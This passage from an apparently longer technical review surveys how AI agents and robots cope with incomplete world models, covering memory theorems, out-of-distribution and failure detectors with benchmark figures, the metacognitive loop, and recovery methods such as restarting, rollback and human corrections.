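A complete model of a world's rules might help an agent little, because the agent could still lack the memory to use it. Conway's Game of Life is an example. It takes place on an infinite grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The complete rule takes two or three sentences to write down. But to predict one cell's colour one step ahead, an agent may need to know the present colours of 9 cells. For two steps it may need 25, and for a hundred steps it may need 40,401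 (201 × 201).

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) examines the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is bigger than any agent, so an agent should keep adapting rather than settle on a fixed solution. The paper uses the Game of Life as one example of an environment that contains its agents, and represents an agent as a finite patch of an unlimited computer. It proves that the agent's capacity is finite however large the patch is, so there are always some patterns of behaviour the agent cannot produce.

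They also prove that an agent in this setting that stops learning performs worse than it could, but only if its objective is what they call interactivity. This means, roughly, behaving in ways that are complex but that the agent can predict by learning from its experience. They describe their claim that interactivity measures the ability to adapt as speculative. So the proof that an embedded agent has limits is sound within its formal setting, while the advice to keep learning depends on a further assumption about what agents should aim for. Neither result shows that a driverless car cannot model the roads well enough.

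### Which gaps matter

The best reply to these arguments is that a model doesn't have to be complete. For example, a vehicle doesn't need to tell a fence from a hedge if it should drive round both.

Yamin and colleagues make this idea precise. They call each set of conditions a domain, and they count an action as near-best if its value is within a fixed tolerance of the best action's value. Two domains are control-equivalent if they have the same near-best actions for every goal in every state. An agent can then treat the two domains as one, however much they differ in other ways. Whether two domains are control-equivalent depends on the goals, since a vehicle that also collects scrap wire would have to tell fences from hedges.

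Even when two domains are not control-equivalent, the agent may not need to tell them apart. If driving slowly is a near-best action on both dry and icy roads, the agent can drive slowly without knowing which kind of road it is on. The difficult case is when no action is good in both domains.

Yamin and colleagues built a small simulated world, ForkWorld, to create that case. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent's goal is to reach either the upper or the lower end. In the normal domain, the "up" command moves the agent up and the "down" command moves it down. In the swapped domain, these effects are reversed. The agent can see its position and its goal, but not which domain it is in. At the fork, the two domains therefore look identical to the agent but require opposite commands.

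Their memory-separation theorem states when an agent must remember something that distinguishes two such domains. It assumes that any sufficiently good policy reaches the same critical state in both domains, with probability at least ρ. The good actions in that state must have nothing in common between the domains, and every good action must be worth at least g more than every other action. If the agent's total score in each domain is within ε of the best possible, and ε is small enough, then what it has in memory at the critical state must differ between the domains. The distance between the two distributions of memory contents, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

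1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ργᵗg) for each domain.

Here t is the time at which the agent reaches the state, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. Suppose the agent always reaches the critical state, delay barely reduces the reward's value, and ε is a tenth of g. The distance is then at least 0.8. If the domains were equally likely, an observer who could read the agent's memory could identify the domain at least 90 per cent of the time.

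In ForkWorld, an agent that always committed to one arm would succeed half the time. The trained agent without memory succeeded only 19 per cent of the time, because training pushed it towards opposite commands at the same spot and it often dithered there. An agent that remembered its last few steps succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and two with a longer-term learned memory reached 75 and 78 per cent. An agent without memory but given the domain's label always succeeded. An agent with both the learned memory and the label reached only 78 per cent, so learned memory was probably hard to train, and missing information may not explain the lower scores of the agents that used it.

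Yamin and colleagues then tried to read the domain from the agents' internal states. The readings were no better than chance when the agents first reached the fork, but were 97 to 100 per cent accurate after an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back.

The theorem does not strictly apply to the agents that had to work out the domain for themselves. When they first arrive, they have no evidence about which domain they are in, so they must sometimes go the wrong way in at least one of the two, and even that short detour makes their performance worse than the theorem allows. How the successful agents recovered is more relevant to brittleness. They noticed that they had moved the wrong way and used the error to work out which domain they were in, which gave them the missing part of their model.

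Designers can use control equivalence to decide what they may safely leave out, but they can check it only for domains they have thought of. A designer who had overlooked the potato in the tailpipe, for example, could not check whether it changes the best action. Designers also need to know which actions are best in each domain, which takes much of the knowledge they hoped to do without.

An agent can also ignore fewer differences as its goals become more varied. Richens and colleagues obtained their result by choosing goals for which each transition probability affects the best choice. A robot that only delivers parcels can ignore most facts about its surroundings, but one that must accept any instruction can safely ignore very few. Designers therefore have a reason to limit a system's range of goals, just as they may restrict its operating conditions.

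### Brooks and the world as its own model

Richens and colleagues summarise the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" as arguing that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from repeated perception and action without any explicit representation of the world. A robot that needs to find the door can look for it, so its information is up to date and nobody has to anticipate the layout of the room. Richens and colleagues grant that agents trained without an explicit model have done well across a wide range of tasks, but they point to growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models.

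Biology offers some support for Brooks. Dietterich observes that organisms survive in a complex and uncertain environment even though any models they have are certainly incomplete and may not be very accurate. He attributes their robustness partly to variety within populations and to backup systems within individuals, neither of which requires an accurate model.

The theorems count against the strongest version of Brooks's view. An agent that succeeds at many kinds of long goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions, because an outsider can recover that information from its choices. Observation cannot replace this knowledge. The agent in the 2025 theorem sees the complete state of its environment at every step, so it does not need to store a description of the present, but it cannot see where an action would lead before taking it.

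But the theorems are compatible with much of his position. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A robot made entirely of reflexes would encode a model in this sense if its reflexes produced the right actions for enough goals. The theorems also don't require a robot with one simple job to have a model, and Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that considers only its next step doesn't need one.

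A regulator is anything that keeps a system in an acceptable state, as a thermostat does. In an older theorem, published in 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that any good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem defines "model" so loosely that even a regulator that always does the same thing could count as one.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version that covers every successful regulator, including robots with no apparent model. They showed that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so the observer can attribute to it the permanent belief that the door is in a position where it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues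 place many systems between the doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must always begin by building a model.

ForkWorld is a harder case for Brooks, because the agent cannot tell from its position whether the commands are swapped. It has to try one and remember what happened. Brooks could answer that a robot able to mark the floor could store that memory in the world. That would work in ForkWorld, since the fork would then look different on the second visit.

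In practice, a robot can also consult only the part of the world that its sensors detect, and the vehicle at the fence could not detect the wire. To detect its lack of progress, it would have needed a stored expectation of progress, which is itself a small model.

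## Noticing at run time that something is wrong

A system can detect that something is wrong by comparing an expectation with an observation. Designers can write expectations down, derive them from training data, or take them from the system's recent observations.

### Checking stated expectations

Anderson and Perlis check written expectations with active logic, a method of automated reasoning in which every inference takes one step of time. A system using active logic holds only the conclusions it has drawn so far, whereas classical logic treats everything that follows from a set of beliefs as already true. The system also holds a belief about the current time, which changes at every step. Its other beliefs carry over to the next step unless they directly contradict each other.

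In their example, someone is waiting in a restaurant for a friend due at noon, and each step of reasoning takes a minute. At 12:00 the friend isn't there, and a rule fires that turns an expectation into a belief once its time has come. Applying the rule takes two steps, so at 12:02 the system holds both "I see my friend" and "I do not see my friend", which comes from perception. At 12:03 a second rule records that these two beliefs contradicted each other at 12:02, and neither carries over. The unmet expectation is now an explicit statement that the system can reason about, for instance by classing it as a missed appointment.

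In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a single contradiction can ruin a program's reasoning. Active logic limits the damage because its inferences take time, so the system can record a contradiction one step after it arises, before drawing many conclusions from it.

The rule catches only direct contradictions, in which one belief is the exact denial of another. A system may believe that the road is clear and that a lorry has broken down across it, and find no conflict until it infers that the road is not clear. Anderson and Perlis accept this limit because no general procedure can tell whether a rich set of beliefs is consistent. They suggest that an indirect conflict that causes trouble may eventually produce a direct one, but that could be too late for a moving vehicle.

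### Scoring how unusual an input is

Many expectations are a matter of degree. Dietterich, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, measures how surprising an observation is with the formula

anomaly score = −log P(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ).

Here P is the probability that the system's model gave to the new observation oₜ₊₁, based on the previous observation oₜ and the action aₜ. With natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. One of his examples is a network of more than 500 automatic weather stations in Africa, where a broken thermometer may report a temperature that is ordinary in itself but very unlikely at the current humidity.

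An image classifier usually doesn't predict the next picture, but a detector can still score how much each input differs from the training examples and reject those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more novel inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. If some familiar inputs score higher than some novel ones, no threshold can accept all the familiar inputs and reject all the novel ones.

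In 2017, Dietterich described a classifier his team had trained to recognise 54 groups of freshwater insects. Samples from real streams also contained leaves, twigs and other animals, and the classifier would misidentify all of these because it had to assign every picture to one of the 54 groups. The team tried rejecting pictures when the classifier had low confidence. At the threshold where it wrongly rejected the known insects and wrongly accepted other things at the same rate, that rate was above 20 per cent.

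In another test, the group trained a separate anomaly detector on the letters A and B and tested whether it could reject C to Z. To miss fewer than 5 per cent of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs as well.

### Comparing recent data with earlier data

A detector can be more reliable if it tests inputs in groups. In change-point detection, it uses a statistical test to check whether the latest *k* inputs and the *k* before them came from the same distribution.

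Suppose the letter detector examines 100 letters in a row and its errors are independent. If the letters are all As and Bs, it will reject about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. If they are all new letters, it will reject about 95. The two cases are easy to tell apart, even though the detector is poor at judging a single letter. Examining many inputs helps less with video, because consecutive frames are similar and tend to cause the same errors.

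The drawback, as Dietterich notes, is that the method detects a change *k* steps late. A camera that takes ten pictures a second needs ten seconds to fill a window of 100 pictures, and a vehicle at 14 miles an hour covers about 60 metres in that time. This may be fast enough to detect a damaged lens but not to avoid a fence. The method can also miss a gradual change, because each window differs little from the one before.

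### When novelties are rare

If novelties are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can outnumber the real ones. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and that a detector misses 5 per cent of novelties and raises false alarms on 50 per cent of familiar inputs, roughly as in the letter test. Out of a million inputs, it flags 950 of the 1,000 novel ones and 499,500 of the 999,000 familiar ones. About one in 527 of its 500,450 alarms is therefore real.

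Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 per cent would still leave 9,990 false alarms against 950 real ones. The rate would have to fall below 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be real. To judge a detector, its users therefore need to know how common novelties will be as well as its error rates.

### Image detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually report two measures, which *DAVIS* (2026) defines. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random novel one, so 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones, which is a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

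*AOE* (2026) gives results for a simple detector that rejects a picture if the classifier has low confidence in its top answer. The tests follow OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark that separates near novelties, which resemble the familiar pictures, from far ones. With a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the detector missed 48 per cent of near novelties and 32 per cent of far ones. The classifier labelled 95 per cent of familiar pictures correctly. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the detector missed 55 per cent of near novelties and 59 per cent of far ones.

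Newer methods do somewhat better. The method in *RankOOD* (2025) missed 47 per cent of far novelties on CIFAR-100. Only G-ODIN did better in that comparison, and it did worst on near novelties. Improving detection of one kind of novelty can make another kind harder to detect. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports large gains on far novelties, especially pictures of textures, but consistently worse results on a difficult set of near ones.

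In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show that some benchmarks also contain mistakes, such as counting a hayfield as novel even though hay is a familiar category. They built a cleaner collection of 3.1 million pictures of objects falling through an industrial sorting machine, covering 444 kinds of object, mostly food. One task is to recognise 12 kinds of wheat and reject everything else. They tested 22 detectors that work with an already trained classifier and concluded that reliable detection is still unsolved, even when the novel objects look very different from the familiar ones.

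### Failure detectors for robots

A robot failure detector can monitor a whole attempt at a task rather than a single image. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, since sharp disagreement suggests erratic behaviour. Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge whether a video shows progress. The simpler detector in *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the consistency and size of the planned movements.

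Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, gave a robot the kind of expectation that the vehicle at the fence needed. They took successful demonstrations and labelled each moment with the fraction of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They then fitted a linear formula that estimates this fraction from the internal activity of the policy π0.5. During a new attempt, the monitor compares the estimate ζ̂ at step *t* with the fraction that would remain in a demonstration of average length μ:

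lag = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ).

If demonstrations last 100 steps on average, the robot should have 40 per cent of the task left at step 60. If the estimate is that 70 per cent is left, the lag is 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if the lag exceeds its threshold. A robot that stopped for a good reason could cause a false alarm, like the vehicle that officials paused in the desert race.

The team tested P² and other detectors on 600 simulated attempts, half of them failures, across six tasks. Like P², SAFE uses the policy's internal activity, but it learns from failures as well as successes. It comes in two versions. Robometer, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, estimates progress from video. The "caught" columns show the percentage of failures detected when 5 per cent of successful attempts cause a false alarm.

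| Detector | Learns from failures | AUROC (%) | Caught by halfway (%) | Caught by the end (%) | Time per check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P² | No | 90.9 | 19 | 64 | 0.026 |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 93.0 | 8 | 77 | 0.12 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 92.3 | 37 | 72 | 0.18 |
| Robometer | Yes | 77.9 | 8 | 33 | 550 |
| Robometer, retrained for these tasks | Yes | 92.2 | 34 | 72 | 550 |

The best of these detectors missed almost a quarter of the failures. None caught more than 37 per cent by the halfway point, although some failures may not have happened by then. Sentinel's consistency check did no better than chance in the same test, with an AUROC of 48 per cent.

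Failures are also rarer in a working robot than in this test. If 1 attempt in 10 failed, P² would raise 64 real alarms and 45 false ones per 1,000 attempts. If 1 in 100 failed, it would raise about 6 real alarms and 50 false ones.

The team also made 20 attempts at each of six tasks with a real robot arm, and measured how well the detectors separated failed moments from successful ones. P² ranks first in the paper, with an average AUROC of 78 per cent, but the paper's averages are not plain means of the task scores. A plain mean gives 72 per cent for P² and 76 per cent for a version of FAIL-Detect, which also learns only from successes. With so few attempts, the ranking is uncertain whichever average is used.

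An attempt may also look normal until the robot makes the movement that ruins it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the risk in both the current scene and the scene it predicts after the next planned movements. It raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold, set using successful attempts.

ReAP was tested on OpenVLA, a robot policy that succeeded in 54 per cent of its attempts. ReAP's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm, was 77 per cent. An older method, FIPER, reached 81 per cent but raised the alarm much later. Its first alarm came on average 81 per cent of the way through a failed attempt, compared with 33 per cent for ReAP, if a missed failure counts as an alarm at the end. FIPER's extra accuracy helps little if the robot needs time to correct the error.

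### What familiar data cannot teach

Some of these errors come from the problem itself rather than from poor detectors. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether a method could learn to detect novel inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, some method's error approaches the lowest possible for its type of detector. This must hold for every combination of familiar and novel inputs under consideration.

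They proved that detection is not learnable if the novel inputs may be anything at all, because some inputs could then be either familiar or novel. Suppose that a tenth of the dogs in a classifier's training pictures look just like wolves, and that every novel picture shows a wolf. A detector that accepts wolf-like pictures makes no errors on dogs but misses every wolf. A detector that rejects them catches every wolf but loses a tenth of the dogs. If α is the share of wolves among the pictures it meets in use, the total error rates are

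- accepting wolf-like pictures: α
- rejecting them: 0.1 × (1 − α).

Accepting is better than rejecting if fewer than 1 picture in 11 shows a wolf, and worse if more do. The training pictures contain no wolves, so they cannot show which choice is right.

Detection may be unlearnable even if no input could be both familiar and novel. Fang and colleagues proved that, in this case, a standard, fully connected neural network can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that a guarantee about ever-growing training data is of little practical use. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that some of these cases remain unlearnable even under a weaker definition of learning, but it provides algorithms for the learnable ones.

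Designers of a system that relies on detecting novelties therefore have to assume something about what those novelties will be like. Fang and colleagues conclude that a system can learn to detect novel images if they clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some of a classifier's errors and reject some of its correct outputs. For example, it would reject a correct reading of a road sign in the classifier's first snowfall and accept a misreading of an ordinary sign on a sunny day. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by how well they discard wrong outputs. Their experiments showed that comparing monitors on novelty detection does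 not identify the best one for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that classifiers often misclassify some of their own training examples, which are the inputs most familiar to them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detectors measure something other than novelty. Some measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training examples, while others measure how uncertain the classifier is between the known categories. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes the two.

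In one study, a detector used the features of a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks to try to recognise dogs as novel. Its AUROC was 53.7 per cent, barely better than chance, because the classifier had not learned the features that separate dogs from cats. According to the study, larger models and more data do not remove the underlying problem.

Despite these objections, the classifier's uncertainty can still reveal some errors on familiar inputs, though it is a poor measure of novelty. When the classifier is confidently wrong, its uncertainty won't help detect either the error or a novel input.

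*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recommends using a different monitor for each of these problems. The paper applies this to a system that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. One monitor checks the operating conditions and might flag thick fog. Another checks whether the picture resembles the training data and might flag an unfamiliar style of runway marking. A third looks for signs that the network is making an error and might flag a detected runway that jumps about between pictures.

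### Failures that violate no expectation

Some failures trigger no alarm because everything the system checks is as expected. For instance, a monitor that compared the lost satellite's orientation with the one its operators had commanded would have detected no mismatch.

In one task, Bhardwaj and colleagues had the real robot pour coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. The robot could spill some while moving normally, and the spilled beans filled only a small part of the picture. P² had an AUROC of 26 per cent on this task, worse than chance. This rose to 84 per cent when the team left the task out of the monitor's training, an odd result that probably reflects the small number of attempts.

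A near miss is even harder to detect, because the outcome is good. Dietterich defines it as an event where a small change to an earlier state or action would have led to a much worse result. If a vehicle narrowly misses a fence it cannot see, its observations still match its predictions. To recognise the near miss, it would need a causal model that predicts what would have happened on a slightly different path. Dietterich describes near-miss detection as under-studied.

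### What monitoring costs

Monitoring uses time and computation that a resource-limited agent also needs for its task. Anderson and Perlis want the monitor to be simple and fast, so it checks the conclusions the system has already drawn instead of searching all those it might draw. They also apply the monitor to its own work. If too much time passes without progress on a problem, the monitor treats the delay as an anomaly, and the system must abandon the problem, postpone it or ask for help.

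The robot detectors vary widely in how long they take to run. Robometer takes 550 milliseconds per check, during which a vehicle at 14 miles an hour would travel more than three metres. P² takes 0.026 milliseconds because it reuses calculations the policy has already made. But it therefore depends on the policy's cameras and network, and may miss whatever they miss.

Every alarm also takes time to investigate, even a false one. At one second each, the 500,450 alarms in the earlier example would take 139 hours, with only about 16 minutes spent on the 950 real ones. A higher threshold would save much of that time but miss more novelties, so designers have to weigh the harm from a missed failure against the time the system can spare for false alarms.

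## Diagnosing the failure and recovering from it

Once a system has detected an anomaly, it can work out what probably went wrong before responding, or it can try something that often helps, such as restarting. The metacognitive loop, the monitoring module that Anderson and Perlis proposed, combines the two.

### One failure, step by step

The loop notes an anomaly, assesses it and guides a response into place. In the version Anderson and Perlis described in 2005, it compares each anomaly with a stored list of types, each with its own list of repairs. If no type matches, the loop falls back on a general response such as asking for help.

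A later version uses three ontologies, which are networks of concepts that run from general to specific. The first contains indications, or signs that something is wrong. The second contains the kinds of failure that could have caused them, and the third contains responses. *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems* (Schmill, Josyula and colleagues) works through the example of a program that moves around a grid and collects rewards.

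Suppose the program steps left into a square that should contain a reward. It expects its horizontal position to fall by one, its vertical position to stay the same, and the reward to arrive. It moves correctly but receives no reward. The loop detects that the failed expectation concerned a reward, and that a value stayed the same when it should have changed. In the first ontology, these two facts lead to the indication "reward not received".

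That indication links to two kinds of failure, a faulty sensor and a faulty model. These link to more specific possibilities, such as a sensor that has stopped reporting or predictions that no longer fit the world. Faulty predictions link to the response "modify predictive models" in the third ontology. From there the loop reaches actions that this particular program can carry out, such as learning faster from new experience or erasing what it has learned and starting again.

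To choose a response, the loop treats the ontologies as a Bayesian network, a set of variables connected by probabilities. Cox and Perlis explain that each variable is either true or false. The loop can observe whether an indication is present, but it has to calculate how probable each failure is and how likely each response is to repair it. It then picks the response with the highest expected utility, which is roughly the chance of success times the value of success, minus the cost of the response.

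As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the missing reward is due to an outdated model and a 30 per cent chance that it is due to a faulty sensor. A successful repair earns 20 points, while relearning the rewards subtracts 6 and recalibrating the sensor subtracts 1. Each response works nine times in ten if it matches the cause, and never otherwise.

| Response | Expected utility at first | Expected utility after relearning has failed |
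|---|---|---|
| Relearn the rewards | 6.6 | −2.6 |
| Recalibrate the sensor | 4.4 | 13.6 |

The loop tries relearning first. If the reward is still missing afterwards, the probability that the model is outdated drops from 70 to about 19 per cent, and recalibrating the sensor becomes the better choice. If no expectation fails after a repair, the loop makes the change permanent.

Earlier versions of the loop went straight from indications to responses. Schmill and colleagues added the middle ontology because one indication can have several causes, and some causes become plausible only when several indications occur together.

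In *The Metacognitive Loop*, Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues list these general responses to failure: try again, ask for help, give up, ignore the problem, make small random changes, confirm the data, check the equipment, shut down, or start training. The designer still has to connect each general response to something the system can do.

### Three small test worlds

The most thorough test of the loop used a grid of 8 by 8 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, started with Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a score for every action *a* in every square *s*. After each action it updates the score:

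Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)].

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, and max Q(s′, b) is the score of the best action in the next square. The discount γ, set at 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, set at 0.5, moves the old score halfway towards the new estimate. The program usually took the action with the highest score, but one time in 20 it moved at random to explore.

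After 10,000 actions, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards. In the most severe case, a corner worth 10 points and a corner worth −10 swapped values. They tested 22 changes, 20 times each, and measured the program's average reward as a fraction of the best possible. Ordinary Q-learning did worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85.

They then added several versions of the loop. The simple version erased everything the program had learned if an expected reward failed to arrive three times in a row. The sensitive version also counted long gaps between rewards and a drop in the average reward as anomalies. Two other versions responded to three anomalies by making the program explore much more for 2,000 actions, either at a steady rate or a gradually falling one. The sophisticated version estimated how serious the anomalies were, and either started again or only increased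 exploration for a while.

| Version | All actions after the change | Last 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple loop | 0.545 | not given |
| Sensitive loop | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| More exploration, steady | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| More exploration, falling | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated loop | 0.567 | not given |

The sophisticated loop improved on ordinary Q-learning by about 7 per cent on average. The gains were much larger after severe changes. After minor changes, the simple loop did slightly worse than no loop, because it threw away knowledge that was still mostly correct. The ranking also depends on how long the test lasts. Steady exploration had the lowest average overall but the highest by the end, because the program gave up rewards at first to learn more about its world.

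The published accounts disagree about when the sophisticated loop under-performed. Anderson and Perlis say it under-performed somewhat after mid-range changes, and Haidarian and colleagues repeat this. But Anderson and colleagues (2006) write that it did at least as well as ordinary Q-learning in every case, though it could do worse than the sensitive loop after severe changes. They suggest that the program avoided a corner that used to be bad, so it seldom detected that the corner had become good. With only part of the evidence, the loop underestimated the change and made too small a correction.

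They also give a rule for when a loop improves performance, leaving aside the computing it uses:

D × V > F × I,

where D is the number of real problems it detects, V is the average benefit of responding to one, F is the number of false alarms, and I is the average cost of an unnecessary response. Given the robot monitor P²'s mix of real and false alarms, responding to every alarm would pay off if a useful response gained more than about 0.7 times what an unnecessary one cost, assuming that one attempt in ten failed. If only one attempt in a hundred failed, a useful response would have to gain about eight times that cost.

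The second test world was a program that took typed orders for moving trains. A user asked it to send the Boston train to New York, saw it send the wrong train, said no, and repeated the order. The original program sent the same train again. With the loop, the program detected a contradiction between the rejected order and the identical new one, inferred that it might have misunderstood "the Boston train", and chose another train. If there was no other train in Boston, it asked for the train's name. A later version, ALFRED, could also ask what an unknown word meant. When told that "Metro" was another name for the Metroliner, it carried out the order.

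The third was Bolo, a computer game in which tanks capture gun posts known as pillboxes. The program captured pillboxes by driving over them, which worked until the experimenters introduced armoured pillboxes that fired back. The loop included an expectation that the tank would survive. After losing a tank, it compared its successes with its failures and found that only intact pillboxes had destroyed tanks. It had no record of an action that damaged pillboxes, so it ranked its actions by how likely they seemed to help and tried them until it discovered that shooting worked.

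### Does the loop only move the problem?

A designer who cannot foresee every failure may also be unable to foresee every useful expectation and response. Haidarian and colleagues raise this objection themselves, conceding that the loop may seem only to "push the problem into another form". They reply that a few general responses work for almost any anomaly. They argue that people muddle through unfamiliar situations this way and learn more specialised remedies as they go.

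Anderson and colleagues offer a supporting argument about expectations: a system is small compared with the world, its designers know how to measure its performance, and anything in the world that matters should eventually affect that performance.

The reply is convincing for responses such as stopping and asking for help, which need almost no diagnosis, but weaker for repairs. In the grid world, the designers chose which quantities to monitor, set the thresholds and wrote the rules for judging how serious a change was. They knew that the rewards would change and that relearning them would help. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that matching the response to the seriousness of the problem works better than ignoring every problem or always responding in the same way.

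The other two tests each demonstrate a single scenario and give no success rates. Schmill and colleagues acknowledge that, in these early studies, the team built the loop together with the program it monitored and gave the loop detailed knowledge of that program. They describe the three general ontologies as still under development, and explain how the train and tank failures would pass through them. The studies therefore don't test the most important claim, that a designer could attach one ready-made loop to an unfamiliar system and expect it to cope.

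The tests may also understate the loop's value. Ordinary Q-learning never stops learning, so it eventually recovers without help. Anderson and colleagues point out that a system with fixed behaviour cannot recover this way, and that some systems should not keep learning after deployment, because random exploration can be disastrous or unusual data can distort what they have learned. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) addresses this concern by proposing a controller that monitors how stable a program's learning is, restricts learning that looks untrustworthy, and later restores trust in it.

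### Restarting and going back

Some recovery methods need hardly any diagnosis. Restarting a computer clears whatever bad state has built up in its memory, even if nobody knows how it got there. David Patterson, Aaron Brown and colleagues argued in *Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002) that bugs, hardware faults and operators' mistakes will always occur, so engineers should work on repairing systems quickly as well as on making failures rarer.

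The case for fast repair follows from the formula for availability, the share of time that a system is working:

availability = time to failure / (time to failure + time to repair),

where both times are averages. A server that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 1,000/1,010 of the time, or 99.0 per cent. That means about 87 hours out of service a year. If engineers cut the repair time to one hour, availability rises to 99.9 per cent and the lost time falls to about 9 hours. They would get exactly the same availability by making failures ten times rarer and leaving the repair time alone, which is often much harder.

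George Candea and colleagues applied this idea to the software of Mercury, a satellite ground station at Stanford. They reorganised the software so that they could restart small groups of components separately, which reduced the average recovery time by about a factor of four. Fast recovery is valuable there because a satellite in low orbit is within reach for only a few minutes at a time.

A related method is rollback, in which a system returns to a saved earlier state. A database can use rollback to cancel a half-finished payment. But rollback restores only what the system has saved, so if a robot breaks a cup, rollback can restore the robot's earlier memory of the cup but cannot repair the cup itself.

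Restarting also fails if the cause is still there, as it would have been for the vehicle at the fence. Availability measures only time, so a fatal crash and a harmless freeze affect it equally if they cause the same amount of downtime.

### Switching to another method

A system that has several ways to do a task can try another when one fails. SATzilla, which Lin Xu, Frank Hutter and colleagues described in 2008, does this for a standard problem in logic, which is to find a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long list of conditions, or to show that none exists. Many programs can solve such problems, but one may take hours on a problem that another solves in seconds.

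SATzilla first runs a couple of these solvers briefly, in case the problem is easy. If it isn't, SATzilla measures features of the problem, such as its size, predicts how long each solver would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, SATzilla runs the next best. SATzilla won three gold medals in the 2007 competition for such programs, even though it consisted of other people's solvers.

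Switching works well here because success is easy to check. Substituting the proposed values into the conditions shows whether they hold. Checking a claim that no solution exists requires a proof, which can be very long. A failed attempt also uses only computing time and leaves the problem unchanged. A robot that has dropped a part behind a machine faces a different and harder problem on its second attempt, and it may not detect that the first one failed.

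### Learning from corrections

Successful demonstrations seldom show a robot how to recover from failure. Developers can collect examples of recovery by supervising the robot as it works. When it starts to fail, a person takes over by remote control and shows it what to do, and the developers add the correction to its training data.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used this approach in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), which introduced a successor to the π0.5 policy. Its method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A second network estimates how close each attempt is to success, and RECAP uses these estimates to label actions as "better" or "worse" than expected. Human corrections always get the "better" label. The policy trains on all the labelled data, and the robot then runs it with the label set to "better".

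The company tested the method on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. It reports that, on some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These results are the company's own, and they don't show how much of the gain came from the corrections, since the robot also learned from its own attempts. The approach helps mainly with later attempts, and a person still has to notice the first failure and step in.

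### What recovery needs

All these methods need enough time between the alarm and the harm. A system that tries responses one by one uses up some of that time with each wrong guess. In the invented example, the loop relearned the rewards before it checked the sensor, which would be harmless in a grid world but perhaps not in a moving car. Designers can put the system into a safe state before diagnosing the fault.

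That requires a safe state to exist. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but an aeroplane has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. A state that is safe for the machine may be dangerous for others, as when a car stops on a railway crossing.

The damage must be reversible, or at least small. The tank program could learn from its destruction because the game gave it a new tank. Trying actions until one worked would be reckless with a real vehicle, particularly if one of the untested actions fired a gun.

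Finally, the fallback must not fail from the same cause as the normal method. Suppose the normal method fails on one trip in 1,000 and the fallback fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 100,000. But if a tenth of the normal method's failures have a cause that also disables the fallback, they fail together about eleven times as often. Testing the fallback by itself would not reveal the shared cause. The same concern applies to automatic backup controllers, even formally verified ones.

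### The San Francisco power cut

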